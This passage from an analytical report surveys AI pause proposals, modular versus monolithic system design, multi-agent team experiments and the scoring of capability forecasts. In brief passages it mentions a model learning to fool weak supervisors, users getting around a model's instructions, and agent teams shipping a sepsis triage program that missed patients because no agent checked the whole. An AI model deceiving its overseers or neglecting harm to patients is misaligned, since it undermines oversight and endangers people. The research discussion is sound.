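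Kaplan also supports a hold before companies use frontier models to develop their successors. According to IT之家, he would combine it with tests of finished models, independent auditors inside the companies and measurements of how much AI is accelerating research. He objects to relying on loss alone because a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

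A limit based on loss would also be hard to set. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where. This is a strong objection to a limit meant to block a particular ability, but a weaker one if the limit only marks where everyone must stop and test, since they wouldn't need to know the results in advance.

OpenAI has left most of the practical questions open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

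Anthropic's measures are more specific, but outsiders can't check them. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. The company could partly answer this criticism by letting its embedded evaluators inspect records of what each new model was used for. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts anyone knows how to specify an assessment that an uncooperative company couldn't game.

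Even if companies comply fully, the delays may be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They concern two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
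|---|---|---|
| 14-day hold, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide distributions, and the second row assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has an effect of only two or three days because the company's other research continues, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. So a pause in one stage of development can delay dangerous abilities by much less than the length of the pause.

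Lifland would like a longer waiting period and, ideally, an international agreement to slow down for many years. He also prefers limiting the compute used for AI research over Amodei's approach, which is to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Compute is easier to measure than capability, and a compute limit doesn't depend on having found the right tests. But a compute limit would miss improvements in efficiency, which a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, describes as a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Companies would need to combine such a limit with tests of what their models can do.

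Many opponents of a US slowdown in AI expect it to put China in the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. The article concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer testing before public release would probably leave the real gap about the same.

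## Choosing between separate components and one trained model

Whatever the size of the step, a developer has to choose between a layered system, built from separately tested parts, and a monolithic one, which is a single trained model. Engineers who build a layered system hope to predict what it can and can't do from what they know about each part. A monolithic system has an average loss that is easy to forecast and, in many fields so far, has performed better, but its developer has no list of parts from which to work out its abilities. The choice therefore depends partly on whether knowing what each part does is enough to predict what the whole system can do.

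### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and early AI researcher, made the best-known argument for components in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Both stop work whenever the telephone rings. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts down an unfinished one, it falls to pieces. Hora joins ten parts into a subassembly that holds together, ten of those into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

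Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes each one he starts with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. If p is the chance of an interruption, the average number of parts a watchmaker has to add to complete an assembly of k parts is

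((1 − p)^−k − 1)/p.

This gives about 2.3 million parts of work per watch for Tempus. For Hora it gives 10.6 per assembly, or 1,174 per watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 times because he counted only about five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, but the average attempt, including the successful ones, takes 9.6.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings:

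| Chance of interruption at each part | Parts Tempus adds per watch | Parts Hora adds per watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 |
| 2% | 30 billion | 1,243 |

Stable parts can thus make a hopeless project feasible, but if interruptions are rare, building them just adds work. The example is also a weaker argument against monolithic AI because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last one after a crash, whereas Tempus has to start over.

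The watch example assumes that ten sound subassemblies always make a sound larger one, so it is not evidence of how the finished watch behaves. Simon did not believe that assumption holds for complex systems in general. He described their parts as interacting in such a way that working out the properties of the whole is "not a trivial matter".

Simon did explain when it becomes easier. One example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Within hours, all the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature, almost regardless of the other rooms. Over several days the rooms also affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict temperatures throughout the building. Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable". He thought they were common in nature but a tiny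 minority of all conceivable systems.

A thousand parts can interact in 499,500 pairs. If they interact only within Hora's subassemblies, a tester has 4,995 pairs to check, or 1% as many. Skipping the other 99% is safe only if the tester is right that they don't matter.

John Gall, an American paediatrician, made a broader claim in a 1975 book on how systems fail. Matuschak's *Gall's law* quotes him as writing that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked, and that one designed from scratch never works and can't be patched into working. Gall based this on experience rather than measurement, and "never" is too strong. GPT-4 started as random numbers and worked after training, although its design had evolved from smaller models that worked. Gall's advice supports small steps at least as much as it supports separate components, since a single trained model can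 also evolve from a smaller one.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks's robot, whose first layer only avoided obstacles, came closest to following Gall's advice with real components. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* describes each layer as a set of small modules that sent short messages over fixed "wires". In the first layer, one module turned sonar readings into a map of nearby obstacles. Another treated each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, and a third moved the robot when the total force became large. A fourth stopped it if something was directly ahead.

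Brooks defined each layer by a class of behaviour, such as wandering without hitting things. A higher layer could override a lower one only by blocking a module's output for a set time or replacing a module's input with its own message. If the connection between two parts became nearly as complicated as the parts themselves, Brooks held that the designer should rethink the connection or divide the system differently.

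Brooks tested the layers together, first in a simulator that added errors to the sonar readings and the robot's movements, then on a real robot in a laboratory and a machine room. The real robot hit nothing over several hours, although he noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. Joining the layers also produced a behaviour that no single layer had. If faulty sonar readings led the exploring layer to choose a goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall could almost cancel out, leaving the robot standing still. A module that detected idleness then made it look for another route.

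The method worked less well on harder tasks. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) describes Herbert, a later robot of the same type built to fetch drink cans from offices. Its abilities were impressive, but there is no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake. Gat quotes another engineer, Hartley, who found that the layers could not be designed independently because upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. Even a small change to the lower layers could mean redesigning the whole controller.

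Gat and other engineers kept the layers but connected them differently. In two robots, Tooth and Rocky III, higher layers gave lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Both robots ran dozens of trials without failing, but their tasks were easier than Herbert's, so the new connections may not fully explain their success. Gat also recommended designing low-level parts to detect their own failures and leave recovery to higher layers, since no one can build a part that never fails on a real robot.

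### Comprehensive AI Services

The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to AI far more capable than people. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed looking at how people develop AI systems and what tasks the systems perform, whereas most writers on the subject had pictured a single mind pursuing goals. In his model, called Comprehensive AI Services, general ability comes from a growing collection of specialised services. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples of these services.

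In Drexler's account, each AI service has a bounded task. AI research would become a set of such tasks, so progress could accelerate a great deal without anyone building one system that did everything. The industry could produce agents, but they would not drive its progress. Because each task is defined, developers could test a service against a standard before releasing it. Drexler is least definite about how services would be combined. He describes how an industry might be organised, so the safety of the combination would depend on whoever put the services together.

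OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after the report. Drexler later wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. One difference that matters a lot for forecasting is that the translation services he had in mind could only translate, while one today may be a general model with an instruction to translate. The same model can also write software or answer questions about chemistry. The instruction limits only what the model is asked to do, so someone who gets around it can use the model's other abilities.

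### Cognitive Emulation

In 2023, the London AI company Conjecture proposed a stricter design called *Cognitive Emulation*, in which systems solve problems for the same reasons people can, using parts that engineers understand. Conjecture aims to keep the whole system's abilities within the human range, where laws and institutions already work reasonably well. It uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and record where it is. Conjecture compares this to Rust, a programming language in which programmers must label any code that bypasses the usual memory checks.

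The main test is whether an engineer could replace a person with one of these systems in any procedure without drastically changing what happens. Conjecture deliberately published few technical details, but it says on its website that it would build AI by component, use language models sparingly and train them for specific, predictable tasks.

One of Conjecture's inspirations was Voyager, a 2023 program that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short pieces of code, and Voyager saved the useful ones as skills that later code could call. The system gained abilities without any change to GPT-4, and a person could read every skill. But a program made of readable parts can still be hard to follow, and Conjecture noticed that Voyager's collection of skills became untidy. It had a sensible skill for crafting a chest, but also one for catching five fish safely and a second version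 of one for mining five pieces of coal.

The language models are the weak point of the design. Using fewer of them reduces the number of places where surprises can occur, but a single call to a very capable model may involve more unexplained computation than the rest of the system combined. To keep that model's abilities within the human range, engineers need to know the upper limit of what it can do, which forecasters can't yet reliably establish.

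### The case for training one model

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the classic argument against hand-built components in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of more computation had eventually far outperformed methods based on human knowledge of a subject. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers began by building in what they knew. This helped at first, but progress levelled off until others succeeded by scaling up search and learning. Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving.

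Conjecture concedes that the trained system did better in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed a lot of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was far stronger and in some ways simpler. Translation changed in a similar way. In 2016, Google began replacing a system that translated phrases separately with a single neural network, and reported about 60% fewer errors on simple sentences.

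A pipeline can do worse than a single model because one stage can discard information that a later stage needs. Suppose the first stage of a speech recogniser gives "beach" a probability of 51% and "speech" 49%, and passes on only the more likely word. The rest of the sentence might favour "speech" by 20 to 1, but a later stage can't choose "speech" because it never receives that option. A system that combined both kinds of evidence would give "speech" a probability of about 95%.

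The same problem affects systems made of several AI agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which one agent often matched a team of agents built from the same model. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who tried 260 configurations and found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks where each step depends on the last.

Commercial pressure adds to the technical argument. Suppose a job takes 50 separate services, and a person spends two minutes checking each result and passing it on. A company can save those 100 minutes by letting a program choose which service to use next, and companies that keep the person will be slower than those that don't. Because the program pursues a goal over many steps, the collection has become an agent, even though each service still has a narrow task.

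### What components can still offer

Sutton's argument is about performance. A method can perform well at chess, Go and translation and still be hard to predict, so his examples don't show which kind of system a cautious developer should build, or that a system needs only one part. AlphaZero combined a trained network that judged positions with a search procedure written by people. Large groups of agents can also do exceptional work. Paliskara and colleagues mention that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Engineers can therefore build layered systems out of trained models instead of hand-written rules and keep much of the advantage Sutton described.

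The best remaining argument for components is that permissions can limit what each one does without anyone having to forecast its abilities. If the surrounding software gives a model no way to delete files, and that software has no security holes, the model can't delete them however capable it is. A single agent with access to everything has no such barriers. But permissions don't limit what happens after the model's output reaches a person or another program that has more access.

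Conjecture accepts that its approach is slower and considers it much safer. Whether anyone will accept that tradeoff depends largely on competition. A hospital might accept a less capable system that it can audit, particularly if the law requires one. A company racing to build the most capable general system probably won't, unless its rivals face the same restriction.

### When the parts respond to one another

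Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that dividing a system into modules is enough. In *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (2023), he compares neural networks to cities, ecosystems and markets, whose parts keep adapting to one another. When a city builds a road to reduce congestion, the extra space attracts more drivers and can make traffic worse. The US government has separate branches, but over time each has extended its power beyond its original role. Steinhardt concludes that feedback between parts makes real modularity almost impossible in such systems.

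This conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Steinhardt doesn't compare the US government with one that has no separation of powers, which might have behaved worse. Brooks's lower layers did not change in response to the upper ones, so their connections stayed as he designed them. The argument also counts against monolithic models, perhaps more heavily, because training adjusts every part of a network in response to all the others. It does show that engineers can't treat parts as independent just because they built them separately.

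Steinhardt's advice includes training models to have limited aims, avoiding feedback that rapidly increases their abilities, using different models that can check one another, and not building some systems at all. He also recommends starting with good supervision, which complicates the case for gradual progress. If developers start with weak supervision and slowly improve it, a model may learn to fool the weak supervisors and then get better at deceiving them as they improve. If supervision is good from the start, successful deception would require a large change in behaviour all at once.

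Using many copies of the same model creates a different problem, because they can all make the same choice and leave capacity unused, even when each copy behaves sensibly. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to service A or service B without seeing one another's choices. The published figures imply that A could complete six jobs and B two, so the group could complete eight at most. In one condition, all the agents saw evidence that A had recently completed a job. When they all responded by choosing A, they completed six jobs and left B idle. If each agent had independently chosen A with 81% probability and B otherwise, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

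Someone who had studied a single agent could have predicted that it would follow the evidence. To predict the lost jobs, that person would also have needed to know that nine identical agents would receive the same evidence and that A had room for only six.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Two studies from late 2026 measured how groups of capable AI agents differ from one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built from the same Claude model. One agent in each team acted as project manager and divided the work among eight coders, who shared a folder but could not message one another.

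In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

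No program could meet both goals. Catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while a program limited to $1,000 could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases. The agents knew about both goals and had to choose between saving money and catching more cases.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than those written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without promoting misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A forecaster could not have predicted the second set of gaps from the first, or either set from tests of single agents.

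To find out why, the researchers had another model read the records of each run. It noted whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained once they allowed for those three behaviours:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
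|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Coders in the teams mostly kept to their own modules, so fewer teams checked what the complete program did to patients. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the psychological finding that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, so the problem is hard to notice when agents are tested one at a time.

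The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task and nearly matched them on the news task, where Opus 4.6 still had a gap of 8 points. The document seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious, since it hardly changed how often teams tested the program. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

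The researchers also had larger teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were less ethical than a single agent's, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than the single agent did. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and a single agent was smaller on this task.

The size of the sepsis gap may not be typical, because the researchers chose the two programming tasks on the basis of earlier work that had found gaps there, and they tested only Claude models. The explanation for the gap is also less certain than the remedy, because the researchers assigned safety leads to some teams and not others but only observed which teams tested their programs. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

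### Agents that serve different people

All the agents in those teams shared one set of goals. Paliskara and colleagues studied a looser arrangement, in which each agent served a different person and all of them drew on the same limited resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In three of the settings, Claude Opus 5 had these results when the agents in a team could exchange messages:

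| Setting and measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget: value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers queuing to add code before a deadline: value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic: booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

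In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. Across the models tested, a coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as a team did.

With the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain all of the drop, but a developer who tested only teams of four would probably have expected too much of a team of sixteen.

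Letting agents message each other did not always help. In the clinic scenarios completed both with and without direct messages, Opus 5 teams did better without them (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. When agents arranged meals and trips, the user's request had been sent to the agent making the booking in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had received it before booking in only 47% to 67% of them. Agents that had not received the request by then were much less likely to honour it.

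Each setting needed its own remedy:

- With the computing budget, adding a team lead helped at every team size. A lead with instructions to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight.
- In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's 84.3% was without those instructions, so this doesn't show that a team is better.
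- For meals and trips, letting only a lead complete the booking made almost no difference. Repeating failed Opus 5 attempts without any change honoured the request 45.5% of the time. Software that blocked a booking until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%.

These experiments mainly show the disadvantage of dividing information and authority between agents. The coordinator received everyone's requests directly and could act on all of them, whereas the teams had to share information and settle conflicts. People with competing interests may still not want to trust one agent with everything.

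### What a builder can ask

Anyone planning to join several parts can first check how narrow the connections are by listing everything one part can send to another or change in it. Brooks's modules exchanged small messages over fixed wires, so he could work through the possibilities. Agents that write free text and edit shared files can affect one another in far more ways. Even a very narrow connection limits the kind of mistake a part can pass on but not how often it makes one. The sepsis programs, for example, still missed patients even though they could output only "treat" or "discharge".

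Developers who train the parts together, or let agents remember earlier exchanges, can no longer rely fully on tests of each part alone, because the parts may have adapted to one another. Developers can check for this by replacing a part with another that does the same job and seeing whether the rest of the system still works. If it doesn't, the other parts had come to depend on undocumented behavior of the original part.

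Finally, someone has to test the whole system with the number of agents and the versions of each part that people will use. Eight parts with two versions each can make 256 systems, so a good result for one may not hold after an update. Like the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, the tester needs the authority to change any part. The tester should also give the whole job to a single agent for comparison. If the single agent does better, the developer needs some other reason to divide the work, such as keeping one person's data separate from another's.

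## Scoring capability forecasts against what happened

Forecasts of an AI system's abilities can be checked once the system is built, whether in steps or in one leap. Several groups published dated, numerical forecasts in 2025 and early 2026, and most underestimated progress, though for different reasons.

### What a forecast needs

A capability forecast should be specific enough to turn out wrong, which "Models will soon be much better at programming" is not. It should name a test, a date, a range and a probability, as in "On 1 January 2026, the best published score on SWE-Bench Verified will be between 75% and 92%, with 80% confidence." (SWE-Bench Verified is a set of real faults in open-source software. An agent passes if its fix satisfies the project's automatic tests.) The forecaster has to publish the forecast before anyone knows the result. It should also settle awkward cases in advance,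 such as whether unreleased models count and how many attempts an agent may make.

A forecaster who gives 80% ranges should find that about 80% of results fall inside them. That is easy to achieve with very wide ranges, so a fair score has to penalise width as well as misses. One standard rule is

score = (upper limit − lower limit) + (2/α) × (distance of the result outside the range),

where α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the range, 0.2 in this case. Lower scores are better. The forecaster should also have to beat a simple trend line, because it takes no skill to predict that AI will improve.

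Forecasts can be scored on METR's time horizon, for example, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By METR's revised figures from January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, so its horizon on that trend would be 60 × 2^(9/7), or about 146 minutes.

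Now add two invented forecasters. One thinks that progress has sped up to a doubling every four months, which gives 285 minutes. The other doesn't want to be wrong and says somewhere between 20 minutes and 40 hours. The first two forecasts run from half to twice their central estimate. METR's result for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. Since horizons grow by doubling, the table counts widths and misses in doublings:

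| Forecast | 80% range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend line | 73 to 293 minutes | 2.0 | 0.13 | 3.3 |
| Four-month doubling | 143 to 571 minutes | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Very cautious | 20 minutes to 40 hours | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |

The cautious forecaster did worst because their range, though it included the actual result, was too wide to plan around. The forecaster who expected faster progress did better than the trend line, but we can't tell from one result whether that was skill or luck.

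Whether the seven-month trend had clearly failed by November 2025 depends partly on the version of METR's test. On the newer set of tasks, the error range for Opus 4.5's horizon is 170 to 729 minutes, which excludes the trend line's prediction of 146. On the earlier set, the same model had a horizon of 289 minutes, with a range of 110 to 1,268. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes on that set, the trend line predicts 137, which is inside the range.

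### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-curve relating success to human time. One way to write the curve is

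P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter. With β at 0.6, for example, it is about a fifth as long, so a model with a 10-hour horizon at 50% would have a 2-hour horizon at 80%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an agent usually needs much less than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often be faster. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

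METR's revision in January 2026 shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. METR fitted the new trend to fewer models, though most of them had also been in the old one. With the new set, the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 became 57% shorter and that of GPT-5 became 55% longer, which made the line between them steeper.

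The error ranges also widen as models approach the hardest tasks:

| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3, April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

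The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which took people about 30 hours, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

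Longer tasks are expensive to produce. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates were twice as long as they should be, horizons in that range would also be about twice as long as they should be, which is equivalent to several months of apparent progress.

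On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results on much longer tasks, for which human times are estimated, and on more open-ended ones. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

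The models did much worse when a task required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

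The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids relying on one set of tasks by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical model behind it, which resembles the methods that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-curve:

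score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 88% on the older and 12% on the newer. The model must be 10 points above the older test's difficulty and 10 points below the newer one's, so the newer test is 20 points harder. A second model that scores 50% on the newer test is 10 points more capable than the first. The older test would hardly have distinguished them, since the second model would score 98% on it. As long as some models take both old and new tests, Epoch can keep extending the scale after the old tests stop being useful.

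The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 154.0 (range 151.5 to 158.4), followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 152.9 (149.8 to 156.6) and GPT-5.2 with 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). These ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. GPT-4's original score of 125.8 is even less certain, with a range of 18 points.

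A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score, so forecasters often convert scores into horizons. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the usual rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then be four doublings, or a factor of 16. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied this kind of conversion to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such an estimate assumes that the rule of thumb, which comes from weaker models, still holds for stronger ones.

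### The February 2025 forecasts for agents

The forecasts that Apollo Research published in February 2025 are unusually easy to score, because they have dates, named tests and ranges. The researchers had first tried six methods on past results from 38 models. They then predicted the scores of the best agents in January 2026, with the low forecast for basic agents and the high one for improved agents:

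| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Reported results by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, software faults | 54% | 87% | about 74% with a minimal agent; 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own tests |
| Cybench, cybersecurity challenges | 55% | 66% | 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's tests, with ten attempts |

The high forecast for SWE-Bench was about 6 points too high, and the low one was about 20 points too low. The researchers had expected improvements to the surrounding software to add 33 points, but they added about 7. A likely reason is that developers had begun to train models to work as agents, so a model no longer needed elaborate software to use its abilities.

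Even the high forecast for Cybench was too low. Allowing ten attempts produces a higher score than allowing one, but multiple attempts are a normal part of strong elicitation.

The researchers also predicted when agents would pass certain thresholds. Their central date for 90% on SWE-Bench was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about a month after the central date. Anthropic gave that model only to selected organisations, so counting only generally available models would give a later date. A forecaster should decide beforehand whether restricted models count.

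The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, was a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1.0, the level of an expert, around December 2026. But the 95% range for reaching expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Nearly any plausible result would fall within that range, so one that did would be little evidence that the method works.

Apollo Research had warned that its approach did not account for models that spend more computation on reasoning, and some of the researchers thought the estimates were too conservative for that reason. They were right about Cybench, but the high forecast for SWE-Bench was not too conservative.

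### Forecasts that expected too little

In April 2026, Lee calculated that models would manage 40-hour tasks some time in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, which is about eleven months at that rate and six months at a doubling every 3.6 months. On the figures that Faisal cites, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week by November 2026. The faster rate therefore gave the better forecast, though the wide error ranges on both the starting and final estimates leave room for doubt.

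Todd made the broadest comparison in October 2026, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public had missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more progress than most, but he also greatly underestimated scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. He had predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

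Todd's miss of 62 percentage points may reflect a timing error of only about a year. If FrontierMath had a slope of 0.2 on Epoch's scale, a model would have to gain 17.5 points on that scale to go from 32% to 94%. The best models gained 20 points in under 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve, so a modest error in timing can produce a very large error in the score. Forecasters who are asked for a score on a fixed date would often do better to predict when models will reach a particular score.

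Todd's comparison is also limited, as any 18-month record would be, because the forecasts were not independent tests of the forecasters. The same improvement in reasoning models could make most of the forecasts too low at once. Company leaders might look just as wrong in a period when progress was slower than expected.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the revision, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The update's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

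A revision shows that forecasters now think their earlier view was wrong, but it doesn't show that the new one is right. The group also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the author. A common score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The author at 65% would score 0.12 if it happens and 0.42 if it doesn't, and the author at 35% the reverse. Even then, a single outcome will be weak evidence about which of them forecasts better.

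### Why the trend lines missed

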